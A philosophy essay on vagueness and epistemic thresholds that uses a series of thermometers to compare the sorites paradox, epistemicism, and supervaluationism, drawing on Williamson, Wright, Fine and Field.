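# Vagueness and Epistemic Thresholds: Is There a Fact About How Much Is Enough?

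## What epistemic thresholds are and how the sorites argument attacks them

An epistemic threshold is the point on a scale at which something counts as good enough to believe, know or trust. The scale is continuous, or nearly so, but the verdict has only two values. A person either believes a claim or does not, and either relies on an instrument or does not. Philosophers have asked since antiquity where on such a scale the verdict changes. The sorites argument, an old argument about heaps of grain, seems to show that it cannot change anywhere.

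Confidence is one such scale. A traveller on the way to the airport who is sure enough that the oven is off does not turn back. Another is justification, the strength of the support a person has for a claim. A teacher who has heard one pupil's account of a fight waits for more, and stops asking after four matching accounts. A third is reliability, the share of cases in which a method gives the right answer. A household keeps a smoke alarm that goes off at burnt toast twice a year but throws out one that does it every morning. A fourth is grain, how finely a measurement or description distinguishes cases. A bathroom scale that shows whole kilograms is good enough for following a diet but useless for weighing yeast.

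### Credence and the Lockean thesis

Philosophers call a degree of confidence a credence and give it a number from 0 (certainty that the claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Keefe (2024), in *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness*, uses an example to show how credence differs from belief. Asked whether London is in England and whether Bern is in Switzerland, she answers yes to both without hesitating, but she is more confident about London. On the usual picture, she believes both claims outright and has a higher credence in the first.

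The Lockean thesis, named after the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, connects belief and credence by holding that believing a claim is rational exactly when it is rational to have a high enough credence in it. Keefe separates this from the claim that believing something is the same as having a credence above the threshold. Both require a number, and any number below 1 looks arbitrary. If the threshold is 0.75, why not 0.749? Nothing about the evidence or the person's state of mind seems to change between the two. Calling the threshold fuzzy may not help much, because a critic can ask why the fuzzy region begins and ends where it does.

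A threshold of 1 is not arbitrary. Keefe discusses the philosopher Roger Clarke, who identifies belief with credence 1 and points out that having no doubt differs in kind from having some. But people are almost never completely certain, so on this view they have almost no beliefs, and most of what anyone says about what others believe is false. Keefe rejects the view for this reason and concludes that "believes" is a vague word, like "tall" or "bald". She adds that confidence may not be the only scale involved. A man who slowly forgets a college neighbour's surname over thirty years spends a long time sometimes able to recall it but usually not, and a steadily falling credence describes that period badly.

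### Vagueness and its neighbours

In everyday speech people call almost any lack of detail vague, but philosophers use the word more narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, most of them consider a term vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, to which the term neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. A man 1.8 metres in height is a borderline case of "tall".

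Some hard cases are hard only because of the method in use. The entry describes a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese. She can calculate his body mass index and, if she is still in doubt, try a weight-for-height chart. As long as some further method would settle the matter, the boy is borderline only relative to the methods she has tried. If no possible method would settle it, he is an absolute borderline case, and the concept of obesity itself becomes the suspected source of the difficulty. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce took this view when he defined "vague" for a dictionary in 1902, writing that such cases are uncertain because "the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate". His explanation is disputed, and one can accept that no inquiry would settle a case without accepting his account of why.

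"Child" is ambiguous because it can mean anybody's offspring or a young person, and a speaker can remove the ambiguity by saying which. But the second meaning is still vague, and a speaker cannot remove the vagueness by privately deciding that "child" means anyone under eighteen, since the word does not have that meaning in ordinary use. Sources disagree about how ambiguity and vagueness are related. Kennedy's *Ambiguity and Vagueness* treats them as distinct kinds of uncertainty about interpretation, while the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the possible readings lie very close together ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm"), unlike the two meanings of "bat". A good reason to keep them apart is that they affect a person's confidence differently. Someone who learns that "bachelor" can also mean a male seal need not become less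 sure that all bachelors are men. But someone who believes that a ferry is seaworthy, and then learns that it is a borderline case of "seaworthy", ought to become less sure.

Vagueness also differs from dependence on context. "Older than the speaker" applies to different people depending on who is talking, but its boundary is always sharp. "Tall for an eighteenth-century French man" specifies its comparison class and still has borderline cases. The two often occur together. Keefe notes that a person who would readily say that the bank is open on Saturday may hesitate to say so once a friend's life depends on it, even though the evidence is the same. If the threshold for belief has risen, both the old threshold and the new one are vague.

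The most damaging confusion in discussions of measurement and forecasting is between vagueness and coarseness. "The chance of rain is between 10 and 90 percent" is coarse and close to useless, but it is not vague, because once the speaker has said whether the endpoints count, every number is either inside the range or outside it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes the same point about "two or four or six", which leaves open which number is meant but has exact conditions for being true. It contrasts "Mary has 11 siblings", which a count will settle, with "Mary has many siblings", which may stay unsettled after the count is finished. A phrase can also be vague without being coarse, as "a hair above 37 degrees" is. One advantage of coarseness is that a less specific claim is more likely to be true. A thermometer can be coarse, but the vagueness is in the phrase "fine enough" that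 people use to judge it.

### The thermometer series

Imagine 501 thermometers, numbered 0 to 500, where number n is accurate to within n hundredths of a degree Celsius. Number 0 is perfect (an idealisation), number 30 may be off by up to 0.3 of a degree, and number 500 by up to 5 degrees. Each is used to tell a patient at 37 degrees from one with a fever of 38.5. Number 0 is accurate enough for this, but number 500 is not, because it could show 41 for the healthy patient and 35 for the feverish one.

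Neighbouring thermometers differ in their greatest possible error by one hundredth of a degree. No nurse would keep number 60 and throw away number 61 on that account. The thought behind this is the tolerance principle: if thermometer n is fine enough, then so is thermometer n + 1. Applied along the whole series, it gives 500 conditional statements, and with them the sorites argument:

- Thermometer 0 is fine enough.
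- If thermometer 0 is fine enough, then thermometer 1 is fine enough.
- If thermometer 1 is fine enough, then thermometer 2 is fine enough.
- And so on, up to: if thermometer 499 is fine enough, then thermometer 500 is fine enough.
- Therefore, thermometer 500 is fine enough.

The argument uses only one rule of inference, *modus ponens*, which goes from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q", and applies it 500 times. The same conditionals also work backwards. Thermometer 500 is not fine enough, so 499 is not, so 498 is not, and so on until even the perfect thermometer is not fine enough.

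The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives three conditions for an argument of this type. The cases must form a finite series along a dimension that decides whether the term applies, neighbouring cases must differ slightly or indiscernibly, and the term must be true of the first case and false of the last. Greenough's *Neutralism and the Observational Sorites Paradox* adds that the context must stay fixed, which is why the job never changes in the thermometer example. Epistemic thresholds easily meet these conditions. For example, credences can run from 0.999 down to 0 in steps of a thousandth, and we can order smoke alarms by their number of false alarms per thousand days. Keefe grants that her account of belief faces a sorites of this kind, and leaves its solution to general theories of vagueness.

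Arithmetic draws a sharp line between thermometers that can show the same reading for both patients and those that can't, but it doesn't settle which thermometers are fine enough. The healthy patient's reading can go as high as 37 plus the error, and the feverish patient's as low as 38.5 minus the error, so the ranges stay apart as long as the error is below 0.75 of a degree. Thermometer 75 is therefore the first that can show the same reading for both. But thermometer 74 might show 37.74 for one patient and 37.76 for the other, and few nurses would base a diagnosis on so small a gap. Many people would be content with thermometer 80, which would confuse the two only if both errors came close to their maximum at once. Choosing the worst-case guarantee as the standard is itself a decision about how much is enough.

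Other versions of the argument need fewer premises. One replaces the 500 conditionals with a single generalisation, "for every n, if n is fine enough then n + 1 is", and reaches the conclusion by mathematical induction. Greenough describes a variant that starts from the premise that no thermometer in the series is fine enough while its successor is not. This premise contradicts the plain facts about the two ends, even though it sounds like a harmless way of saying that the boundary is blurred. In an informal version, the "forced march", a questioner takes a competent speaker along the series and demands a verdict on each case.

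The natural response is to keep the first premise and reject the conclusion. In classical logic, the standard system in which every statement is either true or false, this surprisingly implies that one thermometer is the last that is fine enough. If the reasoning is valid and the conclusion false, at least one of the 500 conditionals is false. A classical conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part false, so for some number k, thermometer k is fine enough and thermometer k + 1 is not. Since a more accurate thermometer is never worse for this job, every thermometer up to k is fine enough and none beyond it is. The proof does not show which number k is, so it could be 52 or 118, for example.

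Defending the tolerance principle does not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on vagueness reports the logician George Boolos's point that a generalisation of this sort implies ludicrous conditionals as well as plausible ones. Here it implies that if the perfect thermometer is fine enough, so is one that may be wrong by 5 degrees. The principle is plainly false, but in classical logic, denying it implies a sharp line between two thermometers that nobody would treat differently. Intuitionists, who use a more restrictive logic, deny the generalisation but refuse to infer that some particular number marks the boundary.

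The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the sorites divides the possible replies into four kinds. One can deny that logic applies to vague words, reject a premise, deny that the argument is valid, or accept the argument and conclude that vague words are incoherent or apply to nothing. Most philosophers reject a premise, but they disagree about what that commits them to.

### The ancient debate

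Eubulides, a Megarian philosopher of the fourth century BC, usually gets the credit for the sorites argument, which takes its name from *soros*, the Greek word for heap. Bobzien (2002) explains in *Chrysippus and the Epistemic Theory of Vagueness* that it began as a game of questions. Does one grain make a heap? Do two? Respondents could answer only "yes" or "no". A respondent who switched from "no" to "yes" had to defend the idea that a single grain makes the difference, while one who kept answering "no" ended up denying that ten thousand grains make a heap.

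The Sceptics used the sorites against the Stoics, who claimed that knowledge was possible. The Stoics based that claim on "cognitive impressions", which come from what is real and match it exactly. The distinction between these and all other impressions is an epistemic threshold, and the Sceptic Sextus Empiricus attacked it directly. He argued that if false impressions lie right beside a cognitive one, nobody should assent even to the cognitive one, because they might go on to assent to the false ones. In Cicero's *Academica*, the sceptical speaker generalises the point, saying that nature has given people no knowledge of exact limits, whether the question is who is rich, who is famous or which things are many.

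Chrysippus, the leading Stoic logician, gave the best-known reply. According to Cicero, when someone asked him step by step whether three is few or many, and so on upwards, his policy was to fall silent a little before reaching "many". The Sceptic Carneades answered that Chrysippus was welcome to snore as well, but somebody would wake him and ask whether adding one to the number at which he had stopped would make many. Cicero's speaker then objects more sharply that a man who says "few" up to nine and goes quiet at ten, while the cases are still clear, is withholding assent from something obvious. If a Stoic may do that with clear cases, he can hardly complain when a Sceptic does it with obscure ones.

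Timothy Williamson, a modern defender of hidden boundaries, has read Chrysippus as believing in a hidden last number that counts as "few", partly because Chrysippus held that every proposition is either true or false. Bobzien argues against this reading. The Stoics allowed that some sentences express no proposition, so Chrysippus could have held that "51 are few" is neither true nor false. Someone allowed to answer only "yes" or "no" would have to keep quiet on either view. Bobzien's case is persuasive, but the evidence is thin: a sentence or two on papyrus and three short passages by opponents. None of it suggests that Chrysippus thought he had solved the paradox.

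### Three questions about a cut-off

A cut-off is an exact point on a scale where a term stops applying. Disputes about cut-offs mix three separate questions: whether a cut-off exists, so that some thermometer is the last one fine enough; what would fix it at, say, number 74 rather than 73; and whether anybody could know where it is. Someone who thinks a cut-off exists must explain what fixes it, but may still hold that nobody could ever find it. For someone who thinks none exists, the other two questions don't arise. A hospital committee that writes "error of at most 0.2 degrees" into its rules creates a cut-off that has an obvious origin and that everyone can look up. Critics will ask whether the committee discovered what "fine enough" already meant or gave the phrase a new meaning.

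The most important distinction is between "we do not know" and "there is no fact of the matter". The Stoics illustrated the first with the claim that the number of the stars is even. Nobody could say whether it was true, but that was no reason to doubt that there was an answer. Bobzien points out that they put such claims in a different class from the steps of a sorites. The second is a stronger claim. It means that nothing in the world or in the use of words makes one answer correct, and even a being who knew everything would have no answer to give. The encyclopedia entry on vagueness offers a riddle as a possible example. If someone cuts one head off a two-headed man, has the man been decapitated? An observer can see everything that happened and still be unable to answer.

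Telling the two apart is harder than the examples suggest. An anatomist can find where a snake's tail begins by tracing down from the rib cage, even though the question sounds as if it has no answer. People who decide too early that a question has no answer stop looking for one, but a long failure to find an answer does not show that one exists. Greenough lists two symptoms of vagueness that every theory has to accept: in a borderline case nobody knows that the term applies and nobody knows that it does not, and no one knows of a pair of neighbours with the boundary between them. Both symptoms would be present if thermometer 74 were the last good one without anyone knowing it, or if there were no last good one, so ignorance of the boundary cannot settle whether there is one.

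There are five competing views on how to explain or remove our ignorance of where the line is. Epistemicism holds that the line is exact but unknowable. Indeterminacy theories, such as supervaluationism, hold that there is no fact about where in the borderline region it lies. Degree views replace the line with a scale of degrees. On purpose-based views, the line depends on needs and stakes, and on operational views, a stated test sets it.

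## The view that a precise line exists but cannot be known

Epistemicists accept that, as classical logic implies, one of the thermometers is the last that is fine enough, though nobody can find out which. Magidor's *Epistemicism and the Sorites Paradox* (2019) gives the same account of "tall", on which everyone is either tall or not tall and a specific height marks the change. Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen have done most to defend the view. They argue from logic that the line exists, and explain separately why nobody can know where it is.

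### The argument from logic and truth

Williamson (1997) argues in *Précis of "Vagueness"* that epistemicism has an initial advantage over its rivals because it keeps classical logic. Classical logic is simple and powerful, has a long record of success, and fits well-confirmed theories in other fields. An engineer who proves that a sensor's error stays below some bound, and concludes that the sensor is "fine enough", applies classical reasoning to a vague phrase without hesitation. Anyone who restricts classical logic has to explain when such reasoning is safe.

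Williamson also argues from the ordinary account of truth that a borderline sentence is either true or false. On that account, the sentence "thermometer 78 is fine enough" is true exactly when thermometer 78 is fine enough, and false exactly when it is not. Suppose that 78 is a borderline case and that the sentence is neither true nor false. Because the sentence is not true, thermometer 78 is not fine enough. Because the sentence is not false, it is not the case that thermometer 78 is not fine enough. These two results contradict each other, so Williamson rejects the supposition.

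The British philosopher Crispin Wright has been the view's most persistent critic. In *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, Wright (1994) points out that someone who believes in sentences without a truth value can read "exactly when" more weakly, to mean only that whenever one side is true, so is the other. If "thermometer 78 is fine enough" has no truth value, the claim that it is true is false, while the sentence itself is neither true nor false, so "78 is not fine enough" does not follow from "it is not true that 78 is fine enough".

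Wright also finds the argument suspiciously strong, since it rules out even the gaps that people leave on purpose. Williamson imagines a word, "dommal", about which speakers lay down only that it applies to all dogs and to nothing that is not a mammal. He is content to conclude that cats are not dommals. Wright compares a panel that decides to interview Jones, and to interview nobody without a PhD, and then adjourns. Few people would infer that Dr Smith is off the shortlist. (The comparison is imperfect, because the panel will meet again.)

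Sorensen thinks "lightweight common sense and textbook logic" are enough to commit anyone to a sharp line, according to *Vagueness and Contradiction*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of his book of that name. One of his arguments uses the sorites against people who deny the line. A sorites for "short man" that moves in steps of ten metres obviously has a false premise. If steps of a given number of millimetres make the premise false, then surely steps one millimetre smaller do too. So every such sorites has a false premise, down to steps of one millimetre. To stop this argument, an opponent seems to need an exact step size at which differences begin to matter, which is another sharp line.

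In another argument, two identical children grow at the same rate, but one starts a moment before the other. The child who starts first becomes tall first, so at some moment the first child is tall and the second is not. The difference between their heights can be arbitrarily small, so "tall" has an exact threshold.

Wright answers both arguments by distinguishing two claims. The first is that a small difference never separates a short man from a man who is not short. The second is that it never separates a *definitely* short man from one who is *definitely* not short. Only the first claim starts a sorites, and a person can believe that "short" is vague while asserting only the second. As for the children, the rule that whoever starts first finishes first holds only when the end of the process is as sharp as its beginning. "Has grown taller" applies from the first tiny increase, but the dispute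 is over whether "is tall" starts to apply that abruptly.

Epistemicists hold that the tolerance principle is false, so they need to explain why nearly everyone finds it obvious. Williamson (2023), in *Heuristics*, gives an example in which Mary is in London when a man whistles at her, and she steps towards him and slaps him. Asked where she was when she slapped him, people answer "London", although a step can take a person out of London. They rely on a rule of thumb that Williamson sums up as "Small changes don't matter". The rule is almost always right, and nobody could get through a day while rechecking everything. People stop applying it when they are aware of a nearby boundary, as they might if Mary lived on the very edge of the city. With a vague term, they aren't aware of any such boundary, so they keep applying the rule throughout the series. This account of the mistake is plausible,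 but anyone who rejects the tolerance principle can use it, including those who think there is no line.

### Margins for error on the thermometer series

Williamson explains why we cannot know where the line is by placing a requirement on knowledge, which he calls a margin for error. In the thermometer case, if somebody knows that thermometer n is fine enough, then thermometer n + 1 is also fine enough. So if thermometer k is the last good one, nobody knows that it is fine enough, because thermometer k + 1 is not.

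1. Thermometer k is fine enough and thermometer k + 1 is not.
2. If somebody knows that thermometer k is fine enough, then thermometer k + 1 is fine enough.
3. Since thermometer k + 1 is not fine enough, nobody knows that thermometer k is.
4. To know that the line falls between k and k + 1, a person would have to know that thermometer k is fine enough, so nobody knows where the line falls.

If k is 74, a nurse who approves thermometer 74 is right but does not know that she is. With a margin of one step, she could still know that 73 is fine enough. Human judgement is rougher than that, so suppose the margin is ten steps, both for knowing that a thermometer is fine enough and for knowing that it is not. Thermometers 65 to 74 are then fine enough and 75 to 84 are not, but no one can know this of any of them. On this view, those twenty thermometers make up the borderline region.

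The requirement resembles the tolerance principle but does not lead to a sorites paradox. If somebody knows that thermometer 20 is fine enough, it follows only that 21 is fine enough, and the next step would require somebody to know that. The paradox would return if people who know something always knew that they knew it. A nurse who understood the requirement, and knew that she knew thermometer 20 was fine enough, could deduce that 21 is fine enough and so come to know it. By repeating this, she would eventually "know" that thermometer 75 is fine enough, which is false. Williamson therefore denies that people who know something always know that they know it. The limit of what people know is then as hard to find as the limit of what is fine enough. He counts this in the view's favour because it predicts higher-order vagueness, which is vagueness about where the borderline region begins and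 ends.

All this assumes that knowledge requires safety from error. In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, Williamson says that a person knows something in a given case only if that case is not relevantly close to one in which she is mistaken. A nurse who would just as readily make the mistake of approving thermometer 75 is right about 74 by luck, so she does not have knowledge about 74.

But it is not obvious what the nearby mistake about thermometer 74 would be. If an error of 0.74 of a degree is good enough for this job, it could hardly have failed to be. The sentence "17 is small", which Williamson discusses, raises the same difficulty, because if it is true of the number, it is true in every possible situation. He answers that the nearby mistake comes from a small change in what the words mean. If people had used "fine enough" differently, by too little for anyone to notice, its cut-off would have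 been at 73. The nurse would still have said the same sentence about thermometer 74, but it would have been false.

Both forms of the safety condition have critics. Wright (2021), in *Intuitionism and the Sorites Paradox*, describes a digital speedometer that is reliable up to some exact speed and erratic above it. Its readings just below that speed seem trustworthy, even though error is very close. People's judgements of colours or thermometers do not become unreliable so abruptly, but the example casts doubt on safety as a condition on all knowledge. Kearns and Magidor, in *Epistemicism about Vagueness and Meta-Linguistic Safety*, argue that the version concerning words would not show cut-offs to be unknowable even if knowledge required it. They also describe cases in which a belief fails this condition and still counts as knowledge.

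Epistemicists agree that there is a line but disagree about why nobody can find it. Sorensen holds that a borderline sentence can be true although nothing in the world makes it true, so there is nothing for an investigator to detect. Williamson's *Knowledge within the Margin for Error* (2007) rejects that explanation, along with Sorensen's criticism of margins for error.

### Explaining ignorance of a line that may not exist

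Wright objects that even if Williamson is right about knowledge, his argument shows only that if there is a sharp cut-off, nobody will be able to locate it. It gives no reason to think that there is one.

His example is a row of 100 soldiers whose heights fall from 6 feet 6 inches to 5 feet 6. Observers judge by eye which of them are at least 5 feet 10. They confidently say yes at one end and no at the other, but in between they hesitate and disagree. People respond to vague words in just the same way, though in this case there is a sharp line. Everybody knows the line exists because they know which property is in question and how to measure it with a tape. People also hesitate over "fine enough", but there is no comparable way to measure it, so their hesitation is not a sign of a hidden line.

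In his earlier article Wright argued that margins for error also leave much of the ignorance unexplained. A person judging canes by eye cannot tell which is the first to reach six feet if each is a sixteenth of an inch longer than the last, but she can measure them. A limit on one method does not show that every method must fail, so an epistemicist who thinks that no method could ever find the cut-off for "tall" needs a further explanation. People also don't know where the line is *not*. If the cut-off comes after thermometer 74, they still can't rule out that it falls between 70 and 71. The four steps above do not explain this, because 70 and 71 are both fine enough. A wider margin, such as ten, does explain it, because knowing that 70 is fine enough would then require 80 to be fine enough, and it isn't.

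Wright's point about justified belief is harder to answer. The derivation depends on the fact that nobody can know something false. But a person can have a justified belief that is false, so the derivation does not explain why nobody has even a justified belief that the line comes after 74. Wright suggests a simpler reason, that neighbours in the series do not differ significantly by ordinary standards of justification. This seems right, and the explanation works whether or not there is a line.

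Wright's main objection is correct about margins for error, but Williamson relies on classical logic, not on those margins, to prove that the line exists. Their disagreement is therefore over whether that logic applies to vague words without further argument, and Wright thinks it doesn't. Like the intuitionists, he rejects the tolerance principle without accepting a sharp line, and he takes no stand on whether every borderline sentence is true or false. Machina and Deutsch (2002), in *Vagueness, Ignorance, and Margins for Error*, add a comparison with physics, where physicists recognise a kind of inexactness that nobody can remove and do not commonly treat it as ignorance. The success of classical logic counts in favour of a line, but most of that success comes from mathematics and science, where people have carefully made their terms precise.

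### What could fix the cut-off

If there is a last good thermometer, something presumably makes it number 74 rather than 73. Williamson says that usage does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that meaning supervenes on use, so two communities could not differ in what they mean without differing in how they use words. Use includes everything speakers do, and would do, with a phrase. For "fine enough", that includes every nurse who sends a thermometer back, every parent who keeps one, and what each would have done with a slightly worse one. Experiments can sample these dispositions, but nobody can list them all or knows the rule that leads from them to a cut-off. The cut-off may also shift as usage shifts. Mahtani's *Can Vagueness Cut Out at Any Order?* describes the resulting picture, in which usage fixes one correct, sharp interpretation of the language.

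The encyclopedia entry raises a doubt about whether anyone could discover the rule. To recognise the right rule, an investigator would have to check that it put the boundaries in the right places, but she cannot know where those places are. So it seems that the rule must be unknowable as well.

Critics object that no amount of usage could pick out one point. Wright asks what in our attitudes, intentions or practices could settle that "tall" begins at exactly 5 feet 10 and 13/31 inches. In *Vague, So Untrue*, Braun and Sider also consider causal relations between speakers and properties, and the idea that some properties are more natural than others, but still find no unique property that "red" expresses.

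The complaint is especially strong for words used to make a statement less exact. Somebody who says that a sofa is about three feet wide wants to allow for error. On the epistemic view, "about" replaces an exact claim with a wider but equally exact one, whose limits the speaker cannot know. An epistemicist can compare this with "water", which people used successfully before anyone knew water's chemistry. Wright replies that people who talk about water intend to leave its nature open to discovery. Nobody who says "stand roughly here" thinks there is anything to discover about where "roughly here" ends.

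Williamson rejects the demand behind many of these complaints, replying in *Wright on the epistemic conception of vagueness* (1996) that we can understand what we say without being able to tell whether it is true. *What makes it a heap?* (1996) argues that much of the resistance to his view comes from the idea that all truths are accessible from the truths of some one language. On that idea, a person who knew every fact about nurses' dispositions should be able to work out the cut-off for "fine enough". If the idea is rejected, usage could fix the cut-off even though the cut-off can't be calculated from usage.

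This deals with the demand for a calculation, but another problem arises if usage is evenly balanced. Suppose speakers are exactly as disposed to call thermometer 74 fine enough as too coarse. Williamson has suggested that a sentence is false by default in such cases, which would make "74 is fine enough" false. But "74 is too coarse" has equal support, and if it is also false, the thermometer is neither fine enough nor too coarse. To avoid this, he must treat one of the opposites as basic, and the balanced usage gives no reason to choose either one.

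Kearns and Magidor offer a more radical solution. They deny that non-semantic facts must fix meaning. *Semantic Supervenience* (Gasparri 2021) describes their argument as a variant of a familiar one about consciousness. Some philosophers think that a creature could be physically identical to a person yet have no experiences, and conclude that physical facts do not settle the facts about experience. Likewise, two communities might be exactly alike in how they use words and in every other non-semantic respect, yet "fine enough" might have its cut-off at 73 in one and at 74 in the other. The mathematical symbol "i" may be an example of a term whose use does not determine what it refers to. The equation x² = −1 has two solutions, i and −i, which play perfectly symmetrical roles, yet "i" seems to name just one of them.

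If Kearns and Magidor are right, an epistemicist does not have to show how usage determines where the line falls. Gasparri defends the usual view against them, and readers who distrust the argument about consciousness will probably distrust Kearns and Magidor's argument too. Even if their argument works, it only removes an objection to epistemicism. It leaves the line's position as a bare fact and gives no reason to believe the line exists.

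Watson (2026), in *Vagueness: Two Myths*, gives up the single line but keeps the rest of the view. He argues that use is erratic in the borderline region and that meaning should be erratic there too. He pictures a wall that shades from black to white but consists entirely of tiny black and white dots, so there is no place where black stops and white begins. Similarly, every borderline case of "bald" would be either bald or not bald, with the two kinds intermixed. This avoids the implausible claim that there is a last bald man. But it works badly for the thermometers, because thermometer 71 could be too coarse for the job while the less accurate 72 was fine enough, which no nurse could make sense of.

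### Disputes with right answers that nobody can reach

Two hospital buyers who have read the same specifications and understand the job disagree about thermometer 78. Wright thinks ordinary practice treats both opinions as acceptable, provided each buyer recognises that the case is marginal. An epistemicist can agree that neither buyer has been careless or misunderstood the phrase, but must add that one of them is wrong. Neither further tests on the thermometer nor a poll of nurses will show which one.

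On this view, the words people use to judge beliefs also have exact thresholds. If the Lockean thesis is true, there is an exact credence at which belief becomes rational, perhaps 0.9137, and a person whose credence is slightly lower ought not to believe. Keefe's question of why the threshold should be 0.75 rather than 0.749 has an answer, though nobody can give it. There is also a least amount of support that makes a belief justified, and two historians who argue over whether a thin set of documents reaches it are arguing about a fact. Knowing something does not guarantee knowing that one knows it, so a research team may already know that a drug works while none of its members is in a position to know that they know it.

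None of this helps the buyers decide what to do about thermometer 78. To *know* that her thermometer is good enough, a buyer needs one that is well within the hidden line, and she cannot find out exactly how large that margin must be. She can be confident that an error limit of 0.2 of a degree is strict enough, but she will never learn how much of the accuracy she paid for was unnecessary.

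## The view that there is no fact in the borderline region

An epistemicist thinks that when two hospital buyers disagree about a borderline thermometer, one of them is right. Many people find it more natural to say that neither is, because nobody's use of "fine enough" has settled the matter. Supervaluationism is the best-known way to develop this idea. On this view, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its terms precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine 1975) is the classic statement of the theory, and Keefe has defended it in a book.

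Fine regards vagueness as a deficiency of meaning. Suppose people introduce a new word, "nice", by stipulating that every number above 15 is nice and no number below 13 is. These rules leave open whether 14 is nice. Nobody could discover the answer, but people could add a rule for 14 without contradicting the existing ones. Fine thinks ordinary vague words have the same kind of gap, although nobody wrote down their rules. An acceptable way of making such a word precise fills the gap without changing any of the clear cases.

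### Acceptable cut-offs on the thermometer series

Suppose the acceptable cut-offs for "fine enough" run from 30 to 80, where a cut-off at 30 means thermometer 30 is the last good one. There are then 51 ways to make the phrase precise.

| Sentence | Acceptable cut-offs that make it true | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer 20 is fine enough | all 51 | true |
| Thermometer 50 is fine enough | the 31 from 50 to 80 | neither |
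| Thermometer 100 is fine enough | none | false |
| Thermometer 50 is fine enough or it is not | all 51 | true |
| Thermometer 60 is fine enough and 50 is not | none | false |
| Thermometer 50 is the last that is fine enough | only 50 | neither |
| Some thermometer is the last that is fine enough | all 51 | true |

Thermometers 50 and 60 are both borderline, but it is clearly false that 60 is accurate enough and 50 is not, since 50 is more accurate. Fine calls such links between borderline sentences penumbral connections, and he uses them as his main argument against theories that only add a third truth value, "indefinite". He imagines a blob of colour on the border between pink and red that is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and red" is false, but "the blob is pink and small" is indefinite. Both sentences join two indefinite halves with "and", so no rule that determines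 a sentence's value from the values of its halves alone can get both right. Supervaluationism gets both right because no way of making the words precise makes the blob both pink and red.

The theory also explains why the sorites argument is so persuasive. Of its 500 conditionals, 449 are true on every acceptable cut-off. Each of the other 51 fails on exactly one cut-off and holds on the other 50, so none of them is false. But every acceptable cut-off makes one of them fail, so the claim that they all hold is false. The argument is valid and its conclusion is false, but nobody can point to a false step. Each way of making the words precise obeys classical logic, so the theory preserves that logic except for allowing gaps between true and false.

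### Whether there can be a last one without its being any particular one

The last row of the table is the hardest to accept. Epistemicists also say that some thermometer is the last that is fine enough, and people who adopted supervaluationism to avoid saying so may feel cheated. Fine replies that the sentence does not make "fine enough" precise. It is true because there is a last thermometer on every acceptable cut-off, but which thermometer that is depends on the cut-off, so no sentence of the form "thermometer k is the last" is true.

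He compares this with ambiguity. John has gone to the river to fish, and somebody says, "Either John went to the bank or he didn't." The remark is true on either meaning of "bank", although neither half of it is true on both. The comparison is imperfect because the speaker has one meaning of "bank" in mind, whereas nobody who says "fine enough" has one of the 51 cut-offs in mind.

Fine also suggests that some of the discomfort has nothing to do with vagueness. There is a greatest number of straws that a given camel can carry without its back breaking, and any particular number sounds arbitrary there too. The point is fair, but we could find the camel's number by experiment.

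The symmetry between i and −i is a better comparison. Suppose an isolated community has discovered the two square roots of −1 and named them "/" and "\\" instead of "i" and "−i". One of their symbols must match our "i", because there are only two square roots to name, but nothing in either community's practice seems to settle which one. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field (2000) takes this example from Robert Brandom and concludes that there is no fact about which symbol matches. If so, "one of them matches 'i'" is true without either symbol making it true, and supervaluationists did not invent this pattern to rescue their theory.

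Wright objects that a supervaluationist has to reinterpret "there is a last one" to mean something other than what it seems to mean. Normally, a person who accepts that there is a last good thermometer will grant that searching for it makes sense, even if the search is hopeless. A supervaluationist denies that the search makes sense. Nobody minds accepting the sentence about the symbols, but nearly everyone wants to reject it about thermometers. This counts against the theory, but it is tolerable because the supervaluationist can say exactly how the result differs from a hidden line.

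### What "no fact of the matter" means

A supervaluationist has to distinguish being fine enough from being *definitely* fine enough. Otherwise, a short argument that Field credits to Williamson rules out borderline cases. The argument starts from the claim that thermometer 50 either is or is not fine enough. If it is, then it is a fact that it is, and if it is not, then it is a fact that it is not. So there is a fact either way. Field, who called his own view a notational variant of supervaluationism in a 1998 mailing-list message, accepts the first step but rejects the next two. He thinks that to call something a determinate fact is to say more than that it is so.

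The usual definition of "definitely" is that a sentence is definitely true if it is true on every acceptable interpretation. Field points out that the acceptable interpretations are presumably the ones that are not definitely wrong, so the definition uses the word it is meant to define. He doubts that anyone can avoid this circularity, and thinks it unreasonable to demand a definition in simpler terms, since nobody can define "not" in simpler terms either. He instead explains "definitely" by its effect on a person's credences.

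Suppose a buyer finds a thermometer with a smudged label. She assigns a probability of 0.3 to its being definitely fine enough (30 or below), 0.2 to its being definitely too coarse (above 80), and 0.5 to its being borderline. On Field's account, her credence that it is fine enough should be 0.3 and her credence that it is not should be 0.2. These add up to only 0.5, and the remaining 0.5 is her confidence that there is no fact of the matter. If she then cleans the label and reads "50", both credences fall to 0, but she remains certain that the thermometer is either fine enough or not. In symbols, Q(A) = P(DA), where Q gives her credences, D means "definitely", and P is an ordinary probability function used only to calculate Q.

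By contrast, when a coin is hidden under a cup, she cannot see which side is up, but her credences in heads and tails are each 0.5 and add up to 1, because she thinks there is an answer. Field's rule therefore separates ignorance from indeterminacy, and the difference affects what people do. He contrasts two mathematicians considering how many real numbers there are, a question that the standard axioms of set theory leave open. The one whose credences add up to 1 looks for evidence, while the other, whose credences do not, regards each answer as a theory worth developing.

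Field accuses epistemicists of blurring the distinction between a fact we cannot know and no fact at all. Lorentz and Einstein agreed that no experiment could show whether two distant events were simultaneous in an absolute sense, but they disagreed about whether there was any fact to show, and physicists treated that as a real disagreement. Field thinks that whether a moderately wealthy man is "rich" is nothing like a question about the unobservable interior of a black hole.

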